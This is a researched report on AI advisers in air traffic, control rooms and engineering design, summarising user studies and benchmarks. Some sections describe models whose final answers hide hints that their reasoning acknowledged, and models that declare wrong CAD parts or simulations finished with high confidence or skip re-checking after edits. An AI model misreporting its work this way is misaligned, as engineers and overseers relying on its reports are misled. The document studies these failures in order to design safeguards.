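A second project, ARTIMATION, compared three displays with 21 participants, a mix of experienced controllers and students about to finish their training. The plainest display, which Hurter, Degas and colleagues call a "black box" in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, showed the recommended routes and instructions. The second added a heat map of safe and dangerous routes that the algorithm had explored. The third, a storyboard, showed the solution step by step, an alternative, and what to do if the controller waited too long.

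All the experienced controllers preferred the black box, mainly because it let them decide faster. Participants warned that the heat map could hide information on the radar and that the storyboard took too long to read. Some students liked the heat map because it left room for their own solutions. Participants thought the detailed displays would be more useful for training and planning.

The name "black box" is a little misleading, because this display also showed the minimum distance between the aircraft. The experts rejected an account of how the algorithm searched, but they still had a prediction of what its advice would do. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, similarly reports that Spanish operational staff in a third project, TAPAS, found it more valuable to see a solution's impact before deciding than to read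 explanations. This fits the argument about verification, since a controller can compare a predicted path with the traffic. However, neither project measured whether any display helped people reject wrong advice, and experts may prefer a display that makes them overconfident.

### When the advice matches the engineer's own plan

Developers personalise advice because people seem to accept it more readily. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes an experiment in which controllers accepted 77.8% of the advice that matched their own style and 66.7% of the advice that matched a colleague's. The difference was not statistically significant, and controllers have sometimes rejected even their own earlier solutions. The survey still finds that the research as a whole points towards higher acceptance of personalised advice.

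Higher acceptance becomes a problem when the engineer and the AI are both wrong. Suppose a controller's plan is wrong in 5% of cases, an independent tool is also wrong in 5%, and their errors are unrelated. Both are wrong in only 0.25% of cases, and the tool's recommendation differs from 95% of the controller's wrong plans. If the tool copies the controller perfectly, both are wrong in 5% of cases, and the controller never gets a warning. The controller may feel more certain, because the software seems to have reached the same answer independently.

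The survey warns that systems built for high acceptance could become too persuasive, and notes that air traffic research has paid little attention to this. CORDIS raises a separate risk that the advice steers people towards one type of solution. MAHALO's software always moved a single aircraft, although some controllers preferred to turn both slightly.

A safer approach is to personalise only choices where several answers are acceptable. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) suggests the distance between aircraft as a suitable preference to learn. A controller who likes an 8-mile gap can have one, as long as the software still checks independently for other traffic. By the same reasoning, a stress engineer might choose the report format and preferred materials, but the AI should not learn which load cases that engineer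 usually leaves out.

### Why written reasons can mislead

A language model can fluently explain any recommendation, but the explanation may leave out what determined the answer. The model generates both the answer and the explanation as text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the computation behind the answer. If an operator asks, "Pump A seems to be failing, what should I do?", the model might agree because the operator suggested it, then cite motor current and vibration as its reasons. The operator would see this as independent support for the diagnosis.

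Researchers test for this by planting hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one version. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. The researchers then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor favours one of the other answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the professor.

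Many current models write a long "thinking" text before their final answer, and the two can differ greatly. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 93% of GPT-OSS-120B's thinking texts acknowledged the hints, but none of its answers did. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 98% and 5%. An engineer who reads only the answers would almost never learn about the hints.

These figures come from a keyword search and depend heavily on the measuring method, so they are only a rough guide. *Lie to Me* used two methods to judge whether reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected what had influenced the answer. One gave 70% and the other 83%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so leaving it out doesn't prove that the reasons are false. That paper tested only small models, but its point applies to the method in general.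 An engineer can't assume that written reasons are a complete record, or that they are invented.

An engineer making a single decision may not need to know how the AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can be useful even if it isn't faithful to that process, as long as a person can verify it. For example, if a model writes that the suction pressure is normal, the operator can read the gauge. Faithfulness matters more when engineers want to learn where a model tends to fail, or when investigators want to know why it gave bad advice.

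*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) supports this emphasis on checking, as it found that sources reduced over-reliance on wrong answers. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which summarises the same study, explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people over-relied less when wrong explanations contained inconsistencies. A model that removes contradictions from its prose without correcting the answer may therefore remove a useful warning. However, *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that both explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

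### Making people think first

If people don't use explanations, designers can try to make them think before they accept advice. The software might delay its recommendation, show it only on request, or prompt the engineer to enter an answer first. Researchers call these methods cognitive forcing.

A 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that asking people to answer before they saw the AI's advice reduced over-reliance more than an explanation did, though participants trusted the AI less. But in *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), answering first increased over-reliance. In that study, 298 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from an AI that was wrong on four of the 15 cases. People who had to answer first accepted significantly more of the wrong advice than people who saw the advice immediately.

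Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to a second opinion. If so, that openness would be useful with a better AI, but here it led people to abandon some correct answers. The setting was also far from engineering, since the decisions had no real consequences and participants spent only about seven seconds on each case. A stress engineer who has done a hand calculation has firmer grounds for rejecting the AI's answer than someone who has glanced at a table of grades. Even so, given this result, a team can't assume that asking people for their own answer first will reduce over-reliance.

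The drawbacks are more certain. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, answering first added 2.6 minutes on average, or about ten seconds per case. *Is That Clear?* notes that people also give lower ratings to methods that make them deliberate. Engineers who have to justify every routine acceptance will probably start typing the shortest text the software allows. It makes more sense to reserve these prompts for decisions that are costly or hard to reverse, and to ask something specific, such as "Which reading would rule this out?"

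### What to show under time pressure and in slow work

An operator with only a few minutes to act needs one recommendation, its predicted result, and a sign that would show it was wrong. For the falling water flow at the chemical plant, the screen at 14:02 might read "Start pump B. Flow should recover by 14:06. If it does not, cut the feed." The recommendation is still wrong, but the operator will find out in time to cut the feed. For the aircraft conflict, the radar could show the new path with the line "Assumes C stays at 31,000 feet".

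The information shown with a recommendation belongs on the screen the operator is already watching. In TAPAS, controllers found the tool more useful after the developers moved it from a second screen to the radar screen. The controllers wanted to see a single solution by default, with the option to look for others. But people often don't ask for more, so the default view should include the evidence most likely to reveal an error.

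Engineers with hours or days can use more kinds of explanation. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend transparency mainly for tasks without time pressure and for cases where the person and the system disagree. A design office can prepare for disagreements by having engineers record a rough estimate first and then ask the AI to explain any large difference.

The advice for controllers is based largely on their preferences, so a team should test its display with some wrong recommendations before adopting it. The table gives a starting point.

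| | Minutes to decide | Hours or days to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted consequences | Always, with the time by which the operator should see them | Always, for the main alternatives as well |
| Stated uncertainty | Only with its cause, such as two sensors that disagree | With its cause, and the tool's past accuracy on similar cases |
| Which inputs mattered | Only missing or doubtful data and key assumptions | The full list, with units and sources |
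| Similar past cases | Leave out | A few, including some where the same advice failed |
| Counterfactuals | Only if a small change would make the action unsafe | The smallest changes that would reverse the recommendation |
| Written reasons | One line that the operator can check against an instrument | Separate claims, each with a source or a calculation |
| A prompt to think first | Only before an action that nobody can undo, and only if there is time | Before the engineer opens the AI's answer to an important question |

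## Fitting AI advice into control-room work

Operators can check a recommendation only with the time and attention their other work leaves them. A display that works well in a quiet trial can therefore fail during a plant upset, even if the AI's advice is just as good. Cognitive ergonomics studies how well work fits people's attention, memory and reasoning, and in a control room that fit largely determines whether anyone checks the advice.

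### How much time is left for a check

Much of a shift is quiet. People can't watch a steady display closely for long, as Bainbridge pointed out, so an operator who suddenly receives advice may first have to catch up on what the plant has been doing. The workload can then rise within minutes, because one fault can set off alarms in every section it affects. Alarm-management guidance usually defines an alarm flood as more than ten new alarms in ten minutes for one operator. If each alarm takes 30 seconds to read and look into, ten alarms in that time take half of the operator's attention and twenty take all of it.

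Suppose a grid operator has ten minutes before a line overloads. Switching takes three of them, because the operator has to direct it by telephone. Eight alarms take another four minutes, and a call from a neighbouring control room takes two. That leaves one minute to check a switching plan, but checking it takes two. The operator has to accept the plan unchecked, ignore some alarms or do nothing. If the alarm system had filtered out four alarms that needed no action, the operator would have had time to check the plan.

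After an interruption, the operator loses more time remembering where the check stopped. Colleagues' actions can also make advice out of date. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) notes that several operators act on the same connected grid at once and sometimes find it hard to coordinate, even when they share a common picture of it. A switching plan that was safe at 14:00 may be unsafe at 14:03 if someone at the next desk has opened a breaker.

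### Why less work can mean less awareness

Workload is the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person can give. Lowering workload can also lower situation awareness, because operators learn the state of the plant largely by working out what is wrong with it.

Suppose the pressure is falling in a methanol tank that a nitrogen supply normally keeps pressurised. One operator checks the nitrogen flow, sees that a pump is still drawing methanol out, and opens the nitrogen valve further. Another follows the AI's recommendation, "Set nitrogen flow to 5.6 cubic metres per hour". If the pressure recovers, the second operator has achieved the same result with less work. But if it keeps falling, the first operator has some idea where to look next, while the second knows only that the recommended flow didn't work. The second operator is also less likely to notice a wrong recommendation,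 because they don't know which readings would contradict it.

This loss of awareness isn't inevitable, since operators could spend the time they save on watching the plant. In the nuclear simulator study by Jamieson and Skraaning, crews' awareness rose with more automation. Advice can also increase workload, for example if operators read both the recommendation and the full procedure it was meant to replace. A team therefore has to measure workload and awareness separately.

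### An AI adviser in a simulated formaldehyde plant

Researchers in Dublin and Turin measured both in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared people who had an AI adviser with people who did not. The paper reports 47 participants, although its groups of 23 and 25 add up to 48. The participants were chemical engineering graduate students, not professional operators, and rated their familiarity with control rooms at 2 out of 5 on average.

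Both groups had alarms colour-coded by priority and could read written procedures on the screen. The group of 25 also had a panel of AI suggestions. A probability model, built mainly from the physical equations of the process, looked for faults, predicted the next ten minutes and compared the expected cost of different actions. A second model, trained by trial and error, then gave an exact setting for a valve or pump. If that setting fell outside the range recommended by the first model, the panel showed only the range. The panel also named the likely cause and listed only the steps needed, sometimes before any alarm sounded.

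Each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes:

1. The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
3. A temperature control fails and adjusting the cooling water doesn't help. The operator has to call a supervisor, who sends someone to fix it, and keep the reactor from overheating during an alarm flood.

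The team timed the first action, such as switching a valve to manual, and the main correction, such as setting the valve to the right value. These are the averages in seconds for 21 people in each group:

| Scenario | First action without AI | First action with AI | Correction without AI | Correction with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| 2 | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| 3 | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

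The AI group was reliably faster to act in the first two scenarios and faster to make the correction in the second. The other differences could be due to chance. Some of the gain probably came from the early warning, since people who hear of a fault sooner can act sooner even if their decisions are no better.

The AI group also got higher marks for overall performance in the first two scenarios, but the team based those marks on how quickly participants recovered the plant. The consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI made the plant safer.

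### Workload, awareness and trust in the experiment

The evidence that the AI reduced workload is weak. Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, and overall scores did not reliably differ between those with and without the AI. Of the six scales, only frustration was clearly lower with the AI. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, analysed data from 41 participants and found that those with the AI had smaller pupils, about 3.3 millimetres wide instead of 3.5 to 3.6. They interpret this as lower mental effort. But pupils also respond to light, and the AI group spent much of its time looking at a different part of the screen. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not reliably differ.

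On situation awareness, the paper by Abbas and colleagues contradicts itself. Its abstract and conclusion report that awareness rose with the AI, while its introduction warns that awareness may fall and that people may over-rely on the system. The results support the warning about awareness. The team used two measures:

- In the first, called SART, participants rated the situation and their own attention and understanding after each scenario. The groups did not reliably differ on any of its ten items.
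- In the second, called SPAM, researchers questioned participants during the scenario about what was happening, why, and what would change next. They scored the answers from 1 to 5. The AI group scored reliably lower overall. It did worse on what was happening and what would change next, but not reliably worse on why.

Even this result is uncertain, because the test was not the same for both groups. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) lists the questions, and the AI group's versions were about the AI's suggestions, such as what they concerned and whether they were clear. Researchers also asked that group the first question as early as the second minute, while many others heard it around the sixth. The safest conclusion is that the AI did not improve awareness and may well have reduced it.

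The experiment can't show whether the students over-relied on the AI, because the team treated its advice as optimal throughout. Participants who acknowledged more of the AI's suggestions tended to have higher awareness scores, which hints against over-reliance, but the team calculated so many correlations that this could be chance.

Participants rated their trust in the AI once, after all three scenarios. Those who trusted it more had acted faster, and this link remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Trust may have made them faster, or they may have trusted the AI because things had gone well. One participant ignored the AI, failed, and still gave it a higher trust rating than a participant who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues think this person realised the advice would have helped. If so, the rating was a judgement in hindsight and doesn't measure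 how much that person relied on the AI during the task.

### What the students did with the advice

The researchers' notes explain some of these results. The notes come from a wider study of 92 people in four groups, which also tested paper procedures and alarms without priorities. Amazu and colleagues report that several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion at first, and others skipped crucial steps while following it. Many preferred the ordinary procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they were running out of time.

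Some participants who used the AI and the procedure together thought that the two contradicted each other, and stopped using the AI. They had no quick way to see that the AI's list was a shortened version of the same procedure. An operator who rejects sound advice for this reason is under-relying on the AI because of its layout, so making the AI more accurate would not help.

The alarm flood in the third scenario was hard for everyone. The supervisor told participants to deal only with the reactor alarm, but none of them did. The AI's recommended cooling temperature also kept rising and falling, so following it exactly would have meant constant adjustment. Advice that changes faster than a person can carry it out is of little use, even if each value is good. The AI group was less accurate and reported a higher workload than when it faced a single critical alarm. Abbas and colleagues suggest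 either fully automating the response in such moments or leaving it to the operator.

They also trained a model to predict whether a participant was about to fail, using alarms, plant data and clicks, and report 95.8% accuracy for the flood scenario. A supervisor might one day use such a model to see when an operator needs help. But the training data came from students in a single simulated plant, so a team would have to test the model again on its own operators.

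Colour-coding alarms by priority, a much simpler aid than AI, made a clear difference to how well supported people felt. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), participants rated how well the display helped them tell which alarms mattered most. In the flood scenario, the average rating was 2.2 without colour-coding and 4.1 with it, apparently on a five-point scale. Both groups had paper procedures and no AI. Adding the AI to prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures did not reliably change participants' ratings of either. These ratings are opinions rather than measures of safety, but a plant that has not yet prioritised its alarms should probably do that before it buys an AI adviser.

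### GridOptions in TenneT's control room

Professional operators already use GridOptions, the Dutch grid company TenneT's tool for relieving overloaded lines. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, explains that the tool recommends changing how substations connect the lines so that current takes other routes. It balances the security of the grid against how complicated each plan is to carry out. Early in 2025, *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* reported that simple plans of this kind could cut congestion by 10–20%, but that the tool covered only eight substations and was too slow for anything but day-ahead planning.

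*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of everyone who used the tool at the time, eight senior operators. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and answered questions about trust. Three of them later did freer tasks and rated the tool's usability and their workload.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
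|---|---|---|
| Success in the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust and acceptance | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

Four operators completed every task without help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. This is good evidence that the operators can use the tool. The usability and workload scores are much weaker evidence, because the researchers chose two of the three operators for their excellent results in the first round. A workload of zero also came from calm sessions with one operator at a time, so it doesn't predict how much effort the tool would take with three alarms sounding.

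None of the tasks included a poor recommendation, as Viebahn and colleagues point out, so the study can't show whether operators would notice one. It also can't show whether the trust score of 69 is too high or too low, which would require measuring how often the tool's plans are sound. The study didn't test whether offering a choice of plans improves reliance, as the developers hoped.

The recordings did show where an error might get through. The operator first chooses the day and version of the forecast, which determines the data in every later view. If yesterday's forecast were loaded, the tables and drawings would all be wrong but consistent with one another. At the end, operators sometimes didn't open the drawing that shows the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. Skipping it saves time, but the operator could miss a small difference from the usual plan.

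### What a one-way recommender lacks

GridOptions presents plans, but operators can't give it information. If an operator knows that a crew is working at one substation, they can reject the plans that use it but can't ask for new plans that avoid it. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes a tool that would accept such limits and search again. The proposal draws on two sessions in which TenneT operators explained their reasoning aloud as they worked.

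The sessions showed that time pressure rises as uncertainty falls. A day ahead, the weather forecasts disagree but nobody has to act. In real time, the problem is clear but there are only minutes to solve it. Koster and colleagues therefore suggest a different exchange for each stage:

- **A day ahead**, the operator picks forecasts that differ and asks which plans would work for more than one of them.
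- **Within the day**, the operator builds up a plan in stages, keeping the parts that work and asking the AI to deal with the congestion that remains.
- **In real time**, the operator narrows the search, for example to one region and to actions that take less than five minutes, and gets a single plan quickly.

This is a design proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether it leads to better decisions. It would let operators use knowledge the AI lacks, but their mistakes would also affect its answer. An operator who wrongly rules out a substation will get the best plan without it, and may take that plan as confirmation that ruling it out was right. Showing the best unrestricted plan as well would be a sensible safeguard, so the operator can see how much worse the restricted plan is.

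Britain's system operator, NESO, compared software that optimises how the grid is connected and judged the software's user interfaces underdeveloped for control rooms. It also found that no product yet dealt with overheating, voltage and stability automatically, accurately and at scale. An operator whose tool checks only for overheated lines needs to know that someone else must check the voltage.

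### Where and when to show the advice

Several documents give detailed guidance on screens and alarms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the guidelines in NUREG-0700 (third revision, 2020) to review control-room interfaces. For alarms, the main documents are the American standard ISA-18.2 (revised in 2016), the international standard IEC 62682 (second edition, 2022) and the industry guide EEMUA 191 (fourth edition, 2024). A team should check for newer editions before writing any of these into a specification.

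The team should begin the design by studying the task and recording, for each decision, which readings operators use, whom they call, how long each step takes and what else is going on at the time. It should watch real shifts, including a busy one, because written procedures leave out the interruptions. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, also includes interviews with people outside the control room. For each function, it separates what operators handle themselves from what needs an expert or outside help. In the formaldehyde plant, such an analysis would show that the third fault needs a field operator, so the most useful advice is to call one early.

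The advice should appear beside the readings that could contradict it. At the chemical plant with the clogged strainer, "Start pump B" should appear next to the suction pressure of both pumps. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as a standalone tool that still needs to become part of the other control-room software, and the three operators who rated its usability gave lower marks for integration than for its other strengths. The advice panel also must not cover anything important. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, which exploded in 2005, overlapping displays had made some critical alarms harder to find.

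The recommendation and the procedure should use the same names, units and number of decimal places, and each recommended step should link to the matching step in the procedure. The students who saw a conflict between the two could then have resolved it in seconds. Buttons with different functions should also be easy to tell apart. In the formaldehyde simulator, one participant pressed the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

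The team can work out how early advice must arrive by counting back from the operator's deadline for deciding. At the chemical plant, the operator has until 14:06 to try pump B safely. Checking the suction pressure takes half a minute, or a full minute if alarms take up half the operator's attention, so the recommendation should appear by 14:05. If the software can't give a confident recommendation by then, it can at least show that the flow is falling and that the cause is unknown.

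Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's suggestions until the operator asks for them, so that operators use their own judgement first. This makes sense when there is plenty of time, but in an alarm flood an operator may forget that the advice exists, and several students missed it even when it was on the screen. Showing a short notice immediately and the full recommendation on request would be a reasonable compromise, as long as the team tests it under load.

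Operators also have to divide their attention between AI advice and alarms. ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that require a timely response, and a team can apply the same rule to the AI. A warning that the reactor will overheat in six minutes should have a sound and a high priority, while a suggestion that would save some energy should wait silently until any alarm flood is over. The team should count the AI's notices as part of the operator's total alarm load. If the AI adds six urgent notices an hour and each takes a minute, they use a tenth of the operator's time.

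Recommendations that change need similar restraint. In the second formaldehyde scenario, the software first diagnosed a fault in the automatic control, then corrected the diagnosis about ten seconds later, when the nitrogen flow had not recovered. An operator who had already looked away would be acting on the old diagnosis. The screen should keep the earlier advice visible but crossed out, and give the reason for the change.

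### When the AI is silent, and when the shift changes

An empty advice panel can mean that the plant is fine, that the software has crashed, or that the situation is outside the AI's conditions of use. An operator who assumes the plant is fine in either of the last two cases will make an omission error. The panel should therefore always show its status, such as "No problem found, all inputs valid at 14:02" or "No advice: two substations out of service, not tested for this." Every view should also show the time and version of its data, so that an operator using a tool like GridOptions can see when a forecast is from yesterday.

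Partial failures need a label too. When the two models in the formaldehyde plant disagreed, the panel showed a range instead of an exact value. That is a cautious design, but an operator who sees only "4 to 7" can't tell whether the display is simplified or the exact value failed a check. A line such as "exact value withheld: models disagree" would give the operator a reason to look more closely. If the AI stops altogether, the alarms, trends and procedures have to remain usable.

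When a shift ends, the operator who checked the AI's advice hands the plan over to someone else. The new operator may see that the AI recommended the plan and a colleague accepted it, and assume it has been carefully checked twice. At Marshall, the mistaken belief in column separation lasted 17 hours, longer than a normal shift, and an AI's wrong diagnosis could carry over from one shift to the next just as easily.

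The handover record should show what the AI recommended, what the outgoing operator accepted or rejected and why, and which checks nobody has done yet. It should also state the conditions that would make the plan invalid. An entry might read "Plan 2 accepted at 17:40. Voltage not checked. Review if wind output falls below 300 megawatts." The incoming operator can then finish the check before relying on the plan. Koster and colleagues propose that the software keep testing an adopted plan against new forecasts and alert the operator when the plan no longer works well enough.

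## Checking AI output in engineering design and analysis

On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a fjord near Stavanger, Norway, while its builders were lowering it into the water for a test. At a depth of about 65 metres, a wall inside the base gave way, and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The loss was about $700 million.

Investigators traced the failure largely to a finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces, or elements, and calculates the stress in each. The elements where the walls met were too coarse and badly shaped, so the analysis understated the shear stress there by 47%. The designers therefore made the walls too weak, and poorly anchored steel reinforcement made them weaker still. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted failure at 62 metres.

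No AI was involved, but the engineers were in much the same position as someone who receives an AI's results today. The standard program they used solved the model it was given, and nothing in the output showed that the model was poor. An engineer can roughly check the shear force in a wall without a computer. Under even water pressure, the wall passes about half the load to each end, so the shear force there, per metre of height, is roughly half the pressure times the span.

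Errors can stay hidden longer in design than in control. An operator who starts the wrong pump can see within minutes that the flow has not recovered. The error in Sleipner A went unnoticed through the rest of the design and all of construction, until water pressure broke the wall. Designers have more time than operators, and they can compare a result with written requirements, drawings and earlier analyses. But if nobody does, the error may not show until the product is built.

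### Parts declared finished but wrong

A silent failure is an output that looks complete and that the AI declares finished, but that fails a requirement. In *Done Is Not Correct* (November 2026), Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G measured how often this happens in computer-aided design (CAD). They wrote specifications for 13 mechanical parts, such as a stepped shaft and a flange with a ring of bolt holes. Language models then wrote code to build each part as a 3D solid, and a program checked the solid's measurements against the requirements.

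Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max) made three attempts at each part with each of three methods, which gives 156 attempts per method:

- **Single attempt.** The model wrote the code once and stated whether the part was finished.
- **Measure before claiming.** After each version, software ran the code and sent back the part's measured size, volume and centre of mass, along with the position and length of every hole. The model could not declare the part finished until it had seen the measurements of its latest version. The software never sent the required values or a verdict, so the model had to compare the measurements with the specification itself.
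- **Separate checker.** The same model took the roles of planner, coder and checker in turn, and the checker judged the part from its measurements.

Silent failures occurred in 14.1% of single attempts, but in only 3.2% when the model had to measure the part before claiming completion. The rates would be higher among the parts an engineer receives, because many of the other attempts produced no usable part.

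| | Correct parts, of 156 attempts | Usable solids declared finished | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 100 | 120 | 22 (18%) |
| Measure before claiming | 121 | 126 | 5 (4%) |
| Separate checker | 96 | 89 | 4 (4%) |

The separate checker made the finished parts about as reliable as the measuring rule did, but fewer parts reached the engineer. Most of the failed attempts with the checker never produced a valid solid, and the checker held back 11 correct parts.

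The measuring method gives the model measurements and restricts when it may claim completion. To separate the effects of the two, Rodrigues and colleagues ran another 156 attempts in which the models got the same measurements but could declare a new version finished before seeing its measurements. The measurements helped much less without the restriction. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14, the share of completion claims that were correct fell from 96% to 68%, and the models built no more correct parts than they had in single attempts.

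The effect on correct claims is far too large to be chance. The difference between 5 and 14 silent failures is less certain. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about once in 18 trials, and one of the four models did slightly worse with the rule. Two of the models also made the extra attempts three months after the original ones.

Most of the errors were large. When the researchers halved every tolerance, no verdict changed. The holes in one 8 mm thick plate were only 5 mm deep. DeepSeek V3.2 made a bushing whose bore stopped halfway through. It noted in its final reply that the bore was half the required length, but still declared the part finished with 60% confidence. In general, the models' stated confidence was little help in spotting silent failures, for which it averaged 93%.

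One specification caused 13 of the 31 silent failures across the three methods. It described an L-shaped bracket with a 60 by 40 mm base and an 8 mm thick wall, but left unclear whether the 40 mm included the wall, so the bracket could be 40 or 48 mm deep. The grading program accepted only 40 mm, while an engineer who scored a sample of the parts without seeing the program's verdicts read it as 48 mm. Without this bracket, the silent failure rates drop to 11.1% for single attempts and 1.4% with the measuring rule. A drawing or one question to the customer would resolve the ambiguity, but the engineer has no reason to ask if the model picks a reading without flagging it.

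The grading program also had gaps. Its first version did not check hole depth, for example, and when the researchers made the program stricter, they found 17 silent failures that the first version had passed.

These rates apply only to the four models and the parts tested, and stronger models exist. The better models made fewer silent failures. In single attempts, 9% of the usable parts that Sonnet and Qwen declared finished were wrong, compared with 33% for Haiku and DeepSeek. With the measuring rule, Sonnet had no silent failures in 39 attempts.

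Rodrigues and colleagues did not test whether engineers would notice the wrong parts. Workshop inspection would catch some of them, such as one with a bolt circle of the wrong diameter. But if the inspector compares the finished part with the AI's CAD model instead of the original specification, a part with the wrong holes will pass because it matches the model.

### Simulations that run but contain physical errors

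Engineers can fairly easily measure whether a part is the right size. Errors in a simulation are harder to see, because the output is a prediction and the engineer usually has nothing to compare it with. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (August 2026), Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues asked language models to write simulation code from written descriptions of mechanisms, such as a Newton's cradle or a slider-crank. They compared each simulation with one that an expert had written. The main test covered 50 mechanisms made of rigid parts, each with 20 sets of random dimensions, masses and other values.

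| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.2 | Eight best open-weight models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulation ran to the end | 99.7% | 98.9% | 90.1% |
| The motion matched the expert's | 96.1% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| The simulation passed every check | 91.4% | 86.0% | 73.0% |

(Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run.)

The last row probably overstates the physical errors, because some mechanisms have more than one correct representation. For example, a combined spring and damper behaves the same as a separate spring and damper. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap between the first two rows is a fairer estimate. By that measure, nearly 4% of the simulations ran without reporting an error but predicted the wrong motion.

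Gerstmayr and colleagues also sorted the errors of five open-weight models. Common errors included joints attached at the wrong point, wrong masses or moments of inertia, wrong spring or joint settings, and wrong starting speeds. Errors in loads and gravity were rare. A simulation can still run with any of these errors, because a solver can calculate the motion of a 20 kg body as easily as a 2 kg body. When the models reasoned at length before answering, errors in mass and inertia fell from about 41 to 10 per 1,000 simulations, but errors in starting speeds fell only from 30 to 24. Mechanisms with flexible parts were much harder because the models also had to create the exact shape of each part. Claude Opus 4.8 got only 65% of these mechanisms completely right.

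Newer AI models have the same problem in a different field. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 build factory simulations, which engineers use to decide how many machines, vehicles and workers a plant needs. Of 243 attempts, 207 produced valid simulations and six hit a usage limit. The other 30 produced simulations that ran but answered the question wrongly, and a check that each simulation could be built and run caught none of them.

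Half of those 30 errors were the same mistake. The agent stopped two machines during the operator's break but didn't stop the operator, so the simulation counted the break as work and showed the operator as busy 94% of the time instead of 88%. The factory's output was still correct, so an engineer who checked only output would have missed the error. In three other cases, the agent got the unit of time wrong. Two of those models had a throughput 60 times too low, although the agent still found the best arrangement of storage space.

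Nine more errors came from one ambiguous sentence in the task, which stated that demand had doubled. The supplied model already included the higher demand, but the agent doubled it again in all nine attempts. An engineer who requested the same analysis several times and compared the answers would not have caught the error, because the wrong answers would have agreed.

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira then wrote eight checks on how a model behaves, such as whether any worker is busy while the machine they serve is stopped. That check found all 15 errors about breaks without a false alarm. Together, the eight flagged 16 of the 30 wrong models, but also 21 of the 207 valid ones. The researchers already knew what the errors were when they wrote the checks, so new errors would probably be harder to catch. Someone had to go back to the request to find the doubled demand, because a factory with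 twice the demand is possible and no check on the model alone could show that it was wrong.

The AI's work also exposed a human error. The researchers asked an agent to rebuild a published welding workshop simulation that experts had made with commercial software. Three versions that the agent programmed from scratch were each about 6% slower than the published model. This difference alone did not show which model was wrong, so the researchers had to look for the cause. They found that the published model reserved the wrong crane during one assembly step. After they corrected it, nine new agent-built models agreed with it to within 0.4%.

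### Results from an earlier version of the design

Even a correct analysis stops being evidence once the design changes. An engineer who thickens a wall and moves a hole can't rely on the earlier stress plot, and an AI agent that makes dozens of changes has to decide after each one whether to rerun the simulation.

*Post-Edit Re-Verification in Simulator-Backed Engineering Agents* (Zhu, Tong and Ren, 2026) tested whether AI agents simulate a design again after changing it. The agent had to adjust a valve to correct low outlet pressure in a simulated gas-processing line, and it could run a process simulator to see the result. Five Qwen models each worked through eight cases three times with an instruction to simulate again after a change, and three times without it. Both versions of the prompt showed whether the design had changed since the last simulation.

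The agents ran a new simulation after their first change, before making another, in 94 of 120 runs with the instruction and in only 32 without it. They reached a confirmed solution in 95 runs with the instruction and 35 without, but this comparison is partly circular because a solution counted as confirmed only if the agent had simulated it. Without the instruction, these models usually did not update evidence they knew was out of date.

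Even when told to run a new simulation, one of the five models did so in only one of 24 runs. It is safer to have ordinary software enforce the rule, as in the CAD benchmark, where the program rejected any claim about a part that the model had not measured. Zhu and colleagues did not test enforcement. A design office could enforce the rule by storing the geometry's version number with every result and blocking a part's release if that number differs from the current version.

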